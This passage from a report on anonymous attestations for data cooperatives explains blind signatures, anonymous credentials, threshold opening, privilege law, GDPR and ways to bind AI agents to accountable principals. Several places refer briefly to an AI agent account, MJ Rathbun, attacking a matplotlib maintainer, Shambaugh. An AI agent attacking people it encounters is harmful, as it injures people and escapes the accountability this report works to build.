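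The EDPB describes one alternative, which is to keep the original data elsewhere and record only a hash computed with a secret key. Alice's provider could store her attestation on its own servers and send it, with the key, to any provider that needed to check it. If she left the network, the providers could delete the attestation and the key, and an outsider could then learn nothing about her from the remaining hash.

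## How does this differ from blind signatures and anonymous credentials?

In a footnote, Hardjono and Pentland credit the word "blinding" to David Chaum, the cryptographer who invented untraceable electronic cash in the 1980s, but their method is different. Chaum's signer cannot see what it signs, whereas in the 2023 scheme the cooperative and the law firm see everything, and information is hidden only from the seller.

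### Chaum's blind signature

Chaum compared his method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip inside, the bank signs the outside, and the signature presses through onto a slip the bank has never seen.

The digital version can use RSA, a common signature method. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, but small numbers work the same way. Suppose a bank publishes n = 3233 and e = 17, while keeping d = 2753 secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 3233, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3233. The bank signs a number by raising it to the power 2753. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 17, which gives the original number.

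Alice wants the bank's signature on 65, the serial number of a digital coin.

1. She picks a secret blinding factor, 7, and raises it to the power 17, which gives 2369. She multiplies 65 by 2369, gets 2034, and sends that to the bank.
2. The bank raises 2034 to the power 2753 and returns the result, 883.
3. Alice divides 883 by 7. Modulo 3233, this means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves 1. She gets 588.

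Raising 588 to the power 17 gives 65, so 588 is a valid signature on her coin. The method works because signing turns 7^17 back into 7, which Alice can divide out.

The bank saw 2034 and 883, but not 65 or 588. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can tell that the signature is its own but not which customer withdrew the coin. Suppose another customer's coin is number 1752, with the signature 2. If that customer had chosen 2058 as the blinding factor, the bank would also have received 2034 and returned 883. Every coin has a blinding factor that would produce these two numbers, so the bank's records fit all coins equally well, and more computing power wouldn't help.

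The drawback is that the bank cannot see what it signs. This is tolerable for cash, because the bank can keep one key for €10 coins and treat whatever it signs with that key as worth €10. It would be odd for an attestation, because the Mesa cooperative would be vouching for an income bracket it could not read. Mesa could use a separate key for each bracket, but a seller with an unpaid bill would still have no way to find Alice.

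*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes a way to identify customers who spend the same digital coin twice, since such coins are easy to copy. Each coin contains the customer's identity, split into a series of paired halves. Either half of a pair looks random, but the two together reveal the identity. At each payment, the shop chooses at random which half of each pair the customer must reveal. A single payment doesn't reveal who she is, but if she spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly ask for a different half of at least one pair, and the bank can then combine the two halves to identify her.

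No court or law firm has to decide whether to expose the user. But the method only catches misconduct detectable by arithmetic, such as spending a coin twice, so it would not have caught MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

### Credentials that leave no trail

Unlike a blindly signed coin, which is good for one use, an *anonymous credential* can be used many times, and its holder can choose which facts to show each time. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) traces the idea to Chaum in 1985. Starting in 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya made it much more practical with signatures that a holder can efficiently prove she has without revealing them.

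She does so with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Claus Schnorr devised a simple one. Suppose Alice's secret is 7 and the public value is 13, which is 2^7 modulo 23. She picks a random number, 4, and sends 2^4 = 16. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5. Alice computes 4 + 5 × 7 = 39 and sends 6, the remainder when 39 is divided by 11, because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier checks that 2^6 and 16 × 13^5 are equal modulo 23, and both are 18. With full-size numbers, somebody who didn't know the secret would have practically no chance of answering an unpredictable challenge correctly. Alice's answer doesn't reveal the secret, because the random 4 masks it.

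BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, put such proofs to work. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2023), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, specify how to sign a whole list of facts at once and later disclose any selection of them. In outline, with some details left out, it works like this:

1. *Issue.* Mesa combines Alice's name, birth date and income bracket into a point B on an elliptic curve. Computers can add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the multiplier. Mesa has a secret key x, picks a random number e, and gives Alice e and the point A = B/(x + e).
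2. *Prove.* The formula for A can be rearranged as xA = B − eA. Alice picks a random number r and sends the seller two points, rA and r(B − eA). The second is x times the first, which the seller can check with Mesa's public key. She also sends a proof, similar to Schnorr's, that the second point contains the income bracket she is showing and other facts that she is not.
3. *Show again.* For the next seller, Alice picks a new r. Both points change and look random, so the two sellers have nothing in common to compare except the bracket and the name of the cooperative.

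Unlinkability is much stronger than leaving out a name. *Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues, 2019), a related credential system, requires it to hold even if the verifier works with the issuer. With such a system, if Mesa and the map seller pooled their files, they would learn only that some member in Alice's bracket had bought the data. With a countersigned attestation, Mesa could find her by looking up serial number 20418.

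Alice could ask for a new countersigned attestation for each seller. The developers of some identity wallets plan something similar, called batch issuance. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026) say in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* that batch issuance stops sellers from linking a user's visits, but that it is rather inefficient and this protection fails if the issuer and a seller collude. In the countersigned scheme, the law firm would also have to check every new pair.

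Anonymous credentials can still leak information. A rare attribute or an internet address can identify the holder, and the seller normally learns who issued the credential. Flamini and colleagues describe how the holder can instead prove only that the issuer is one of an approved set. For 64 issuers, the proof takes less than 5 kilobytes.

Alice's anonymity is permanent, which is the larger problem for a counterparty. If she does not pay, the seller has a valid proof but cannot trace it to anyone.

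### Keeping a way back to the holder

In a *group signature*, a member signs on behalf of a group without revealing which member she is, but an authority called the *opener* can find out. Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991, and BBS began as part of a group signature scheme.

In a common design, the signer encrypts her identity so that only the opener can read it, and attaches it to her signature. She also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity is hers. Without that proof, she could encrypt a false name and nobody would know until the opener tried to read it.

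Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank applied the same idea to identification in 1998 and called it *identity escrow*. Alice gives the seller information that a third party could use to identify her, and a guarantee that the third party will succeed. After the initial setup, the third party does nothing unless somebody needs Alice's name. Hale Price, by contrast, has to handle every countersigned attestation before Alice can use it.

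Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 system added *optional anonymity revocation* to credentials. Alice could include her encrypted identity when she bought on credit and leave it out when she only wanted to prove her age. This division seems sensible because a seller who has already been paid may have no reason to ask for recourse.

All these schemes let a single opener unmask people in secret. *Threshold opening* requires at least k of n openers to cooperate. It relies on secret sharing, which a straight line can illustrate for k = 2 and n = 3. Suppose the secret is 5, and someone draws the line y = 5 + 3x and gives three openers one point each, at heights 8, 11 and 14 for x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two openers can redraw the line and read the secret from its height at x = 0. One opener can't, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

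Naaz, Pavan Kumar B and colleagues, in *Integrating Threshold Opening with Threshold Issuance of Anonymous Credentials over Blockchains*, build threshold opening into a credential and test a prototype on the Ethereum blockchain. When the user applies, she encrypts the opening information to the openers and proves that it is correct. Each opener then keeps a private register with one share per user. A high threshold protects the holder better but makes it easier for openers to block a request. If three of five openers must agree, a victim's request fails when three refuse or go out of business.

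| Scheme | Who can link two uses | Who can identify the holder | What the counterparty can verify | What happens if one party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countersigned attestation | Anyone who sees both copies | The cooperative or the law firm | Both signatures, and later the disclosed name against the hash | The firm can leak or withhold a name; the cooperative can invent a member |
| Chaum's blind signature | Nobody, if each token serves once | Nobody, though the 1988 version exposes double spenders | That the signer issued the token | The signer can issue extra tokens but cannot trace honest users |
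| Anonymous credential | Nobody | Nobody | That the issuer signed the attributes shown | The issuer can certify falsehoods but cannot trace honest users |
| Group signature or identity escrow | The opener | The opener | That the signer belongs to the group and the opener can name them | The opener can unmask people secretly or refuse to act |
| Credential with optional revocation | The opener, where the holder included an identity | The opener, in the same cases | The attributes, and that the opener can name the holder if an identity is included | As with a group signature, but only for those uses |
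| Threshold opening | Any k openers together | Any k openers together | The attributes, and that k openers can name the holder | One opener learns nothing alone if k is at least 2; n − k + 1 can block an opening |

None of these schemes stops an issuer from certifying something false, so five honest openers could cooperate flawlessly and still produce an invented name.

### Was the cryptography ready?

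Hardjono and Pentland knew of this work and decided against using it. They wrote that most or all of the anonymity schemes had not gone through rigorous standardisation or seen extensive field use, where bugs and design errors are usually found. They said the same of recent proposals based on zero-knowledge proofs.

This judgment was somewhat too harsh even in 2023. One of the schemes they cite, Enhanced Privacy ID, was already in Intel's processors, and ISO had published standards for anonymous signatures ten years earlier. Orrù lists further deployments, including Signal's private groups, Apple's relay for hiding internet addresses and Tor's system for distributing entry points to its network. But most of these prove that someone may use a service, rather than attesting to a customer's income bracket and then letting a lawyer find the customer.

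Standards have since advanced unevenly. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the IETF, published a specification for RSA blind signatures in October 2023, the same month as the data cooperative paper. In 2024, the IETF published the core standards for Privacy Pass, which lets a visitor show a website an unlinkable token instead of solving a puzzle to prove they are human. The IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* include a newer credential that lets a server limit how often an anonymous client returns. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025) proposes another variant.

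BBS is less settled. IRTF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026) was still a draft as of its January revision and is intended to be informational, so it would not be a formal internet standard even when finished.

Europe's digital identity wallets are perhaps the best test of the 2023 argument, because EU law requires their technical framework to enable unlinkability. But the wallets use ECDSA, a conventional signature that is the same each time the credential is shown. Flamini and colleagues explain that a national identity credential may use only cryptography from an approved list, which does not include zero-knowledge proofs, and that the secure chips in phones do not support the newer signatures. They estimate that a BBS proof takes about 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte on hardware that supports it. If both the issuer and the phone keep using ECDSA, working around it takes about 400 milliseconds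 and 300 kilobytes, which is clumsy but usable.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly concluded in *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) that anonymous credentials are not new but are not yet widely used. Although the wallets use conventional cryptography, they have been slow to arrive. Member states must offer them by the end of 2026, but Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that nobody had deployed or certified one by early 2026.

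The work closest to AI agents is at the IETF. In July 2026, its group on authenticating bots considered a system in which bots sign their requests under a known identity and an anonymous alternative, with 40 minutes scheduled for each (IETF, 2026). *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes the alternative. An organisation called an anchor vets bots, perhaps by checking that each belongs to a registered company, and gives them endorsements. A bot proves to a website that it has an endorsement and receives a credential with a usage limit. The proof includes a code that stays the same for that site during a set period, so the bot can't redeem one endorsement repeatedly to get a larger allowance.

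The site learns which anchor vouched for the bot, but not which bot it is. Rescorla and Barnes accept that the site therefore cannot use the credential to block a particular bot, audit its behaviour or link its visits to each other. They also warn that their early draft has had little security analysis. If matplotlib had relied on such credentials, Shambaugh could have limited the number of requests from each bot. He could also have complained to the anchor, but the anchor could not have used the credential to tell which of its clients he meant.

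So the 2023 objection is now much weaker for proving a fact anonymously, but it still applies to finding the holder afterwards. None of the IETF and IRTF work described here standardises an opener. *Foundations of Anonymous Signatures* (Bobolz, Diaz and Kohlweiss, 2024) suggests that adoption has been slow partly because each project wants a slightly different balance between privacy and usefulness, so engineers must adapt the cryptography and prove it secure again. The paper offers a general construction that lets designers adjust what the signer shows and what an opener can learn.

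### Giving the law firm an opening key

Their construction also suggests a hybrid in which the law firm opens identities instead of archiving them. Neither they nor Hardjono and Pentland describe this hybrid.

Hale Price publishes an encryption key and a signed statement of the conditions under which it will act as opener for Mesa's members. Mesa gives Alice a BBS credential containing her name and income bracket. When she buys the map data, her software encrypts her name with Hale Price's key and proves to the seller that the encrypted name is the one in Mesa's credential. The proof also covers the seller's name, the date and a random number from the seller, so a dishonest employee cannot reuse it elsewhere.

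If Alice does not pay, the seller sends everything it received to Hale Price. The firm decrypts the name and decides whether to disclose it. If it discloses the name, it adds a proof that it decrypted correctly, as the opener does in the construction by Bobolz and colleagues. Anyone can check that proof, so the firm cannot blame Bob for Alice's debt. The firm can instead write to Alice and tell the seller only that it has done so, which lets the seller reach Alice without learning who she is.

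Alice benefits because Hale Price does not learn her name unless somebody complains. It keeps no archive of signed records for a thief to copy, and neither Mesa nor the firm can connect her purchases by comparing records with sellers, unless the firm uses its key. But anyone who stole that key could read every name that sellers had stored, so dividing it among several openers would be wise.

The law firm, Hale Price, would also no longer compare two versions of each attestation, because the seller's computer would check the proof instead. This would save work, but the firm might not know who its clients were until one of them was in trouble. Lawyers normally check for conflicts of interest before they take on a client, and Hale Price could discover when it opened the name that it already represented the seller.

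The seller also can no longer recognise a bad customer who returns. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes an extension to BBS that would help. Alice would show the same pseudonym each time she returned to a seller, but a different one to each seller. If Mesa allowed each member only one underlying secret, one member's 88 agents would all show the same pseudonym on a site like Moltbook, and the site could ban them together without knowing whose they were.

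Unlinkable credentials are also easy to lend without anyone noticing. If Alice gave hers to a friend, the opener would still name Alice. Flamini and colleagues recommend tying a credential to a secret key inside a device, and Bormann (2026), in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs*, drafts a format that supports this. This binding is awkward for an agent on a rented server, which would have to reach Alice's device or have its own protected key.

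The encrypted name creates a long-term risk that an ordinary BBS credential avoids. Looker and colleagues note that a large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures but could not uncover the facts a BBS proof hides. It could, however, break the conventional encryption around Alice's name, including in proofs that sellers had kept for years. Encryption that resists quantum computers exists, but proving in zero knowledge that it contains the right name takes more computation.

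Signal is the nearest large-scale precedent. Its users prove to the server that an encrypted entry in a group's membership list matches their own credential, and the other members can decrypt the entry. Adapting this to a law firm would still take specialist programmers and an independent security review, whereas a cooperative could issue countersigned attestations with ordinary certificate software. For a pilot with a few hundred members, the 2023 design is probably the better choice, provided it adds the secret random number to the hash. The hybrid becomes more worthwhile as members and purchases increase, because the law firm's archive becomes a more tempting target and sellers have more records to compare.

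## What stops the law firm from naming the member, and what can force it to?

In either version of the scheme, a lawyer can find out who the member is. Hardjono and Pentland rely on attorney-client privilege to protect that information, and they require the firm to work somewhere that recognises it. But they cite Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which covers the professional duty of confidentiality. That duty determines whether the firm may volunteer a name, and it protects Alice, the buyer of map data, fairly well. A court can still force the firm to name her unless privilege applies, and in the United States privilege probably doesn't protect her name at all.

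### The duty of confidentiality

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* forbids a lawyer to disclose information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, the representation implies permission to disclose it, or one of seven exceptions applies. States adopt the model rule with changes. According to the commentary in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), the duty covers this information whatever its source, and also forbids hints that could reasonably lead someone else to it. Hale Price, the law firm, therefore could not tell the seller that its customer is a dentist in Tucson and let the seller search for the name.

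Three of the exceptions matter most here. A lawyer may disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to comply with a court order or other law. A lawyer may also disclose it to prevent or repair substantial financial harm from a crime or fraud that the client used the lawyer's services to commit. The model rule permits these disclosures but doesn't require them, though North Dakota requires disclosure when somebody's life is at stake.

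Many complaints from counterparties would fall outside the exceptions. If Alice simply fails to pay a $300 bill, she has broken a contract, which is not fraud. If she obtained the attestation planning never to pay, the countersignature helped her commit fraud, but $300 is probably not a "substantial" injury. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh, and carelessness with an agent isn't fraud either.

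Hardjono and Pentland leave it unclear whether the firm should give a name on request or wait for a legal demand. For an American firm, Rule 1.6 largely settles this. A careful lawyer who receives an ordinary letter of complaint will pass it on to the client but will not reveal who the client is without the client's consent.

When a lawyer receives a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016) tells the lawyer to try to notify the client first, even a former one. If the client wants to resist or cannot be found, the lawyer must raise every reasonable objection. If the court still orders disclosure, the lawyer must consult the client about an appeal, but need not appeal for a client who cannot be found. When disclosing, the lawyer should reveal only what is necessary and ask the court to limit who sees it.

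A lawyer therefore defends an unreachable principal by default, and may have to do so unpaid. The opinion suggests that lawyers' engagement letters require clients to keep their contact details current, answer promptly and pay the costs of responding to a subpoena. A firm that advertises itself as a way to reach people has strong reason to include those terms.

### When a client's name is privileged

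Privilege is narrower than confidentiality. The American Bar Association magazine GPSolo (2023) describes it as a rule of evidence that keeps opponents and third parties from obtaining confidential communications between lawyer and client. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976, quoted in Holland & Knight 2020), the Supreme Court limited it to disclosures that a client needed to make to get legal advice and might not have made without the privilege. A client's name seldom meets that test, so American courts generally treat it as unprivileged.

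The exception comes from *Baird v. Koerner* (Barnes, 1960). In 1956, accountants found that some taxpayers had paid too little income tax, though the government was not investigating them. The taxpayers' lawyer asked Alva Baird, a tax attorney in Los Angeles, how to put them in the best position if it ever did. Baird then sent the tax authorities a cashier's check for $12,706.85, with a letter saying that it came from one or more taxpayers whose names he had not learned. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded to know who had employed him. He refused to say, and a district court held him in contempt.

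The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. The payment amounted to an admission that the clients owed tax, so identifying them would have revealed what they had told their lawyers in confidence. The government had also argued that Baird was only a transmitter of money, like a banker. Judge Barnes rejected this because Baird had discussed the case in detail and given advice. Hale Price would have more trouble rebutting the government's argument, since it compares two documents and files them.

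Barnes also listed circumstances in which a name would lose its protection, including when the client starts a lawsuit or hires the lawyer with future crimes or frauds in mind. The second reflects the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes privilege from communications a client makes to further a crime or fraud. A client keeps the privilege when asking a lawyer whether past trades were illegal, but not when seeking help with future illegal trades. Because the exception depends on the client's purpose, it would not normally apply to an honest principal whose agent misbehaves.

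### Taylor Lohmeyer

The most relevant modern case is *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm P.L.L.C. v. United States of America* (Barksdale, 2020). Taylor Lohmeyer, a firm in Kerrville, Texas, advised clients on estates and taxes. The IRS audited one client and found that the firm had formed eight offshore entities for him in the Isle of Man and the British Virgin Islands. In 2017, he and his wife admitted that he had earned more than $5 million in unreported income from 1996 to 2000, and he paid almost $4 million in tax, interest and penalties.

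The IRS suspected that other clients had done something similar but didn't know who they were. In October 2018, it served the firm with a *John Doe summons*, a demand for records about taxpayers the IRS can't yet name. To get one, the IRS must persuade a judge, without the other side present, that the summons concerns an identifiable person or group, that there is a reasonable basis to suspect them of breaking tax law, and that the information isn't readily available elsewhere. This summons covered American clients who had used the firm to set up or run foreign accounts, companies or trusts at any time from 1995 to 2017.

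The firm accepted that client names are not usually privileged but claimed the exception for every document. It argued that the IRS already knew what advice the firm had given, so the names would supply the missing part of the confidential communications. It relied mainly on two earlier cases.

In the Third Circuit's *U.S. v. Liebman* (1984), a law firm evaluated real estate partnerships for investors and told them that its fees were tax-deductible. The IRS knew about this advice, disagreed with it, and asked for the names of everyone who had paid the fees. The court refused because the list would have shown who received that specific advice. It added that the IRS could have asked for the names of clients who had paid fees if the request had not referred to the advice.

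In the other case, *Reyes-Requena* (1991), an anonymous person had paid for a drug defendant's lawyer. The judges read sealed evidence and concluded that the payer was also a client, and that revealing the name would expose the payer's confidential reason for hiring the lawyer, so they kept the name secret.

Judge Barksdale found neither case close enough. Unlike in *Liebman*, the IRS had not identified specific advice and then asked who received it. The names would show only that each client had taken part in at least one of many kinds of transaction. One of the firm's partners had also sworn that, as far as he knew, no other client had received the audited client's advice on earned income, which undercut the claim that the IRS knew what the others had been told. The judges in *Reyes-Requena* had sealed evidence about a particular client, but Taylor Lohmeyer made a blanket claim of privilege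 and never produced a privilege log, which justifies the claim for each document. The court ordered the firm to comply with the summons.

The Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against rehearing the case, according to its December 2020 order in *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm P.L.L.C. v. United States of America*. The accompanying dissent reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a name is still privileged whenever it would reveal the client's confidential purpose, even if the government doesn't know the exact advice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm PLLC v. United States* (2021).

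A later dispute began when hackers broke into the law firm Covington & Burling. The Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the names of affected clients so it could look for illegal trading. According to Troutman (2023), Covington conceded that names are not presumptively privileged but argued for two exceptions much like those in the earlier cases. A judge rejected the privilege claim but ordered Covington to name only seven of nearly 300 clients.

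### What is in the firm's file

No American court seems to have ruled on an archive of attestations. The table applies the existing rules to what Hale Price might hold about Alice and her cooperative, Mesa.

| Item | Why it exists | Probably privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attestation with Alice's name | To support the blinded one | No |
| Countersigned blinded attestation | To show to sellers | No |
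| Log of serial numbers | To answer inquiries | No |
| Mesa's questions about how to answer a subpoena | To get legal advice | Yes |
| Alice's explanation of why she didn't pay | To get advice about the dispute | Yes, if the firm is her lawyer |

A seller wants the plain attestation, and Mesa creates it so that Alice can do business. She would need one even if she had no legal question. Sending it to a lawyer doesn't change its business purpose. TaxProf Blog's *9th Circuit* (2013) describes a lawyer facing tax evasion charges who had to surrender her tax records even though her own lawyers held them. Canadian Lawyer reports a case in which the phone company SaskTel had to identify the subscribers behind certain internet addresses for a man pursuing an online defamation claim. SaskTel could not protect that factual information by keeping it in its legal department's files, but the court required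 the man and his lawyers to keep the names confidential and use them only for the lawsuit.

Hale Price's best argument for withholding the name would come from *Liebman*, but the exception there protects a name only when disclosing it would reveal a privileged communication. A seller who asks about attestation 20418 already knows everything relevant in it except the name, so disclosing the name would complete the document. That document is a certificate of Alice's income, though, which isn't a privileged communication. The name wouldn't reveal a secret motive either, since anyone who sees a blinded attestation can tell that its holder wants to deal without being named.

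The answer might change if the principal had also sought legal advice. Suppose an employee asks Hale Price whether she can lawfully expose her company's safety violations, then uses an attestation to send the evidence to a regulator anonymously. Naming her would reveal who had asked that question. *In re Kaplan* (1960), summarised in the Michigan Law Review note *Evidence–Attorney-Client Privilege*, supports keeping her name secret. A lawyer had passed information to New York City officials for unnamed clients, and the court let him withhold their names, partly because they had given the information for a public purpose.

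In ordinary cases, though, weak privilege makes the scheme useful to a counterparty. If privilege covered Alice's name, the countersignature would lead the seller to a lawyer whom no court could order to reveal it. Hardjono and Pentland want the name to stay hidden until a legal demand arrives, which works only if the demand can succeed. The scheme protects Alice's name from curious sellers, but she shouldn't expect it to stop a judge from ordering the lawyer to disclose it.

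She also has to worry that, after *Taylor Lohmeyer*, the IRS might try to summon the names of everyone for whom Hale Price had countersigned a certain kind of attestation. A broad request may be easier to defend than a narrow one, because each name reveals less about what that client discussed with the firm. The encrypted version of the scheme would reduce this risk, since the firm would have no list of names to hand over.

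### Who is the client?

Only a client can consent to disclosure or claim privilege, so the firm has to know who its client is. Hardjono and Pentland describe the firm as representing the cooperative or, alternatively, the individual member, and elsewhere they write that the client is "the cooperative and its members".

If Mesa is the only client, Hale Price does not represent Alice. Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.13, a lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation, not its members. Hale Price must still keep Alice's name confidential, because it learned the name while working for Mesa. But Mesa can consent to disclosure without her agreement, so her only protection is Mesa's own duty to her and any promises in its bylaws.

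If Alice is the client, she can refuse consent and instruct the firm to fight a subpoena. That gives her more protection, but Hale Price might then have 100,000 clients and would have to check each one for conflicts of interest. The seller would also be writing to Alice's advocate rather than to a neutral record-keeper.

Hale Price can represent Alice and Mesa jointly until they disagree. Suppose Alice says the map data were defective and wants to stay unnamed, while Mesa wants to name her because sellers have begun to reject its attestations. Hale Price cannot argue for both, and it might have to stop representing either of them just when the seller needs an answer. It would still hold the archive and have to respond to a court order.

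Joint clients generally cannot claim privilege against each other, either. In the English case *Serendipity Centre v Tinson* (2026), a company similarly could not claim privilege against its former sole director, who had given the lawyers their instructions and received their advice (Solicitors Journal, *The Serendipity Centre Ltd v Tinson*). If Alice had dealt with Hale Price directly, Mesa might likewise struggle to keep the firm's advice from her.

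If Alice is the client, communicating through Mesa can also destroy privilege, because it shares information with an outsider. According to Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), a report for a Stanford project that Pentland leads, *United States v. Kovel* (1961) allows an intermediary who is necessary to help the lawyer give advice. An interpreter or an accountant who explains a client's books can qualify. Mesa mostly delivers a certificate, which doesn't help anyone give legal advice.

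A firm that leaves open the question of whom it represents may damage its credibility when a dispute arises. McGuireWoods' *Federal Court Condemns Law Firm's Inconsistent Client Identity Positions in Discovery Dispute* (2026) discusses a firm that represented San Francisco but told a court that it did not represent the city's emergency medical agency and could not act for it. The court criticised the firm for not keeping to that position.

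The clearest solution is probably to make Mesa the only client and tell members so in writing when they join. The membership agreement could state when Mesa will consent to disclosure, promise Alice notice, and give her time to hire her own lawyer. It could also record her advance consent, but a firm that represented Alice herself should be careful about relying on it. In *Baird*, Barnes cited an 1897 California case in which a court refused to let a lawyer rely on a client's written waiver of privilege. A modern court might well be more flexible, but the consent should at least describe particular situations, such as an unpaid debt above a stated amount.

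### England and the European Union

English courts have been more willing to protect a client's name. Legal Futures' *High Court rules that identity of client is covered by privilege* describes a company that provided services to governments and wanted solicitors to identify a former client who had published the company's confidential information on an anonymous blog. The judge, Sir David Eady, refused to order this, saying that privilege can cover a client's identity. The case is uncomfortably close to Shambaugh's, since the company had found the right law firm and still could not get a name.

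Later English cases reached the opposite result, although they concerned people who communicated with lawyers during litigation. Legal Futures' *Identity of person instructing solicitors not covered by privilege* reports that a company called Loreley failed to keep secret who was authorised to instruct its solicitors. Osborne Clarke's *Asset tracing and enforcement* describes a case in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel had obtained a document through an anonymous intelligence consultancy. The other side alleged that the document was forged and asked the court to make the firm name the consultancy. The court found that the name was not privileged and ordered the firm to disclose it. Debevoise's *Be Careful What You File* (2025) summarises the test as whether the identity would reveal something about the content of a privileged communication, which is close to the American exception.

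Where English privilege does apply, even the solicitors' regulator cannot override it during an investigation, according to a ruling reported by Exall (2026) in *The SRA Cannot Compel a Solicitor to Disclose a Client's Privileged Documents*. Law360's *SRA Takes Carter-Ruck Privilege Fight To Top UK Court* reports that the regulator plans to ask the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal in what appears to be the same dispute.

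EU law protects the client more by default. In a 2022 case brought by the Flemish bar association, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to private life protects the existence of a legal consultation as well as its content, so clients can ordinarily expect their lawyer not to tell anyone that they have consulted one. In 2024, the court extended this protection to advice on company law, after Luxembourg's tax authority ordered a law firm to hand over its files on a client. Both decisions concern lawyers who advise or defend clients, so a firm that only archives certificates might not be covered. Even so, a seller would have more reason to worry about a countersignature from a Luxembourg firm than from a Texas firm.

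Hardjono and Pentland tell cooperatives to choose a jurisdiction that recognises privilege. A counterparty should also ask whether courts there would order the firm to disclose a member's name.

### Is a blinded attestation personal data?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a person somebody can identify. The plain attestation clearly qualifies, and so does the blinded one when Mesa or Hale Price holds it, because they can match it to Alice. It is less clear whether the blinded attestation is personal data when the seller holds it.

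The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The court held that whether such data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

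This is of limited help to the seller. Deloitte had no access to the SRB's list, but a countersigned attestation names a firm that keeps such a list and takes legal inquiries. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. A seller who could realistically obtain Alice's name through a court is in much the same position. The better the scheme works for sellers, the more likely the GDPR is to apply to their copies. If the hash lacks a secret random number, the seller may be able to identify Alice without asking anyone.

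A seller in the EU would be wise to treat the attestation as personal data. The seller would need a lawful reason to keep it, such as a possible claim for payment, and should delete it once that reason has gone. When Mesa collects Alice's data, it should tell her what kinds of businesses will receive her attestations, even if none of them could ever learn her name. This is because the court assessed the SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data from the SRB's own point of view, at the time of collection, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

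## How could the chain be extended from a member to an AI agent?

No published design appears to put AI agents into the countersigned scheme, although several come close. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person can authorise an agent in a way that others can check. Both people who proposed the 2023 scheme co-wrote the paper, as did Alan Chan, but its design has no law firm and doesn't aim to hide the person's identity. The closest system anyone has built is a Chinese national registry, which ties agents to verified people without revealing those people's names to the businesses they deal with.

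*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes that registry and points out that holding somebody responsible for an agent's action requires linking the action to the agent and the agent to its principal. Shambaugh could tie the attack on him to the MJ Rathbun account, but he could not tie the account to a person. The 2023 scheme has the opposite gap, because it ties a document to Alice, the buyer of map data, but does not tie an agent's order to that document.

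### Identity binding and authenticated delegation

Chan and colleagues define *identity binding* as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. The identity can be linked to a single instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. This matters because thousands of people may run the same model. Alice's data cooperative, Mesa, already authenticates her when she joins, so the extension mainly has to add the link.

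Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity. A counterparty could then ask the intermediary to reveal the identity or to "use it appropriately", perhaps by forwarding a bill. They don't specify who may ask or on what conditions. They also note that several parties may share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its actions, and the company that employs them. A plain attestation for a company's agent might have to name all three.

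*Authenticated delegation*, as South and colleagues define it, lets a seller verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has given the agent the necessary permissions. It uses three signed files called tokens. An identity provider such as Google issues a token about the user, and an agent token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons.

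The drawback for Alice is that the identity provider can follow her agent from one service to the next. South and colleagues mention giving each service a different pseudonym for the user, and they leave privacy-preserving delegation to future research. The countersigned scheme could be one way to do it. Mesa and Hale Price, the law firm, would keep Alice's delegation, and the seller would see only a blinded statement that it exists.

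*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme without a trusted intermediary, in which a time-limited delegation ties the agent's actions directly to a human's digital identifier. This removes a firm that could leak the human's name or ignore letters. But the seller either knows the name from the start or, if the identifier is a pseudonym, has nobody to ask for it.

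### Alice's agent buys map data

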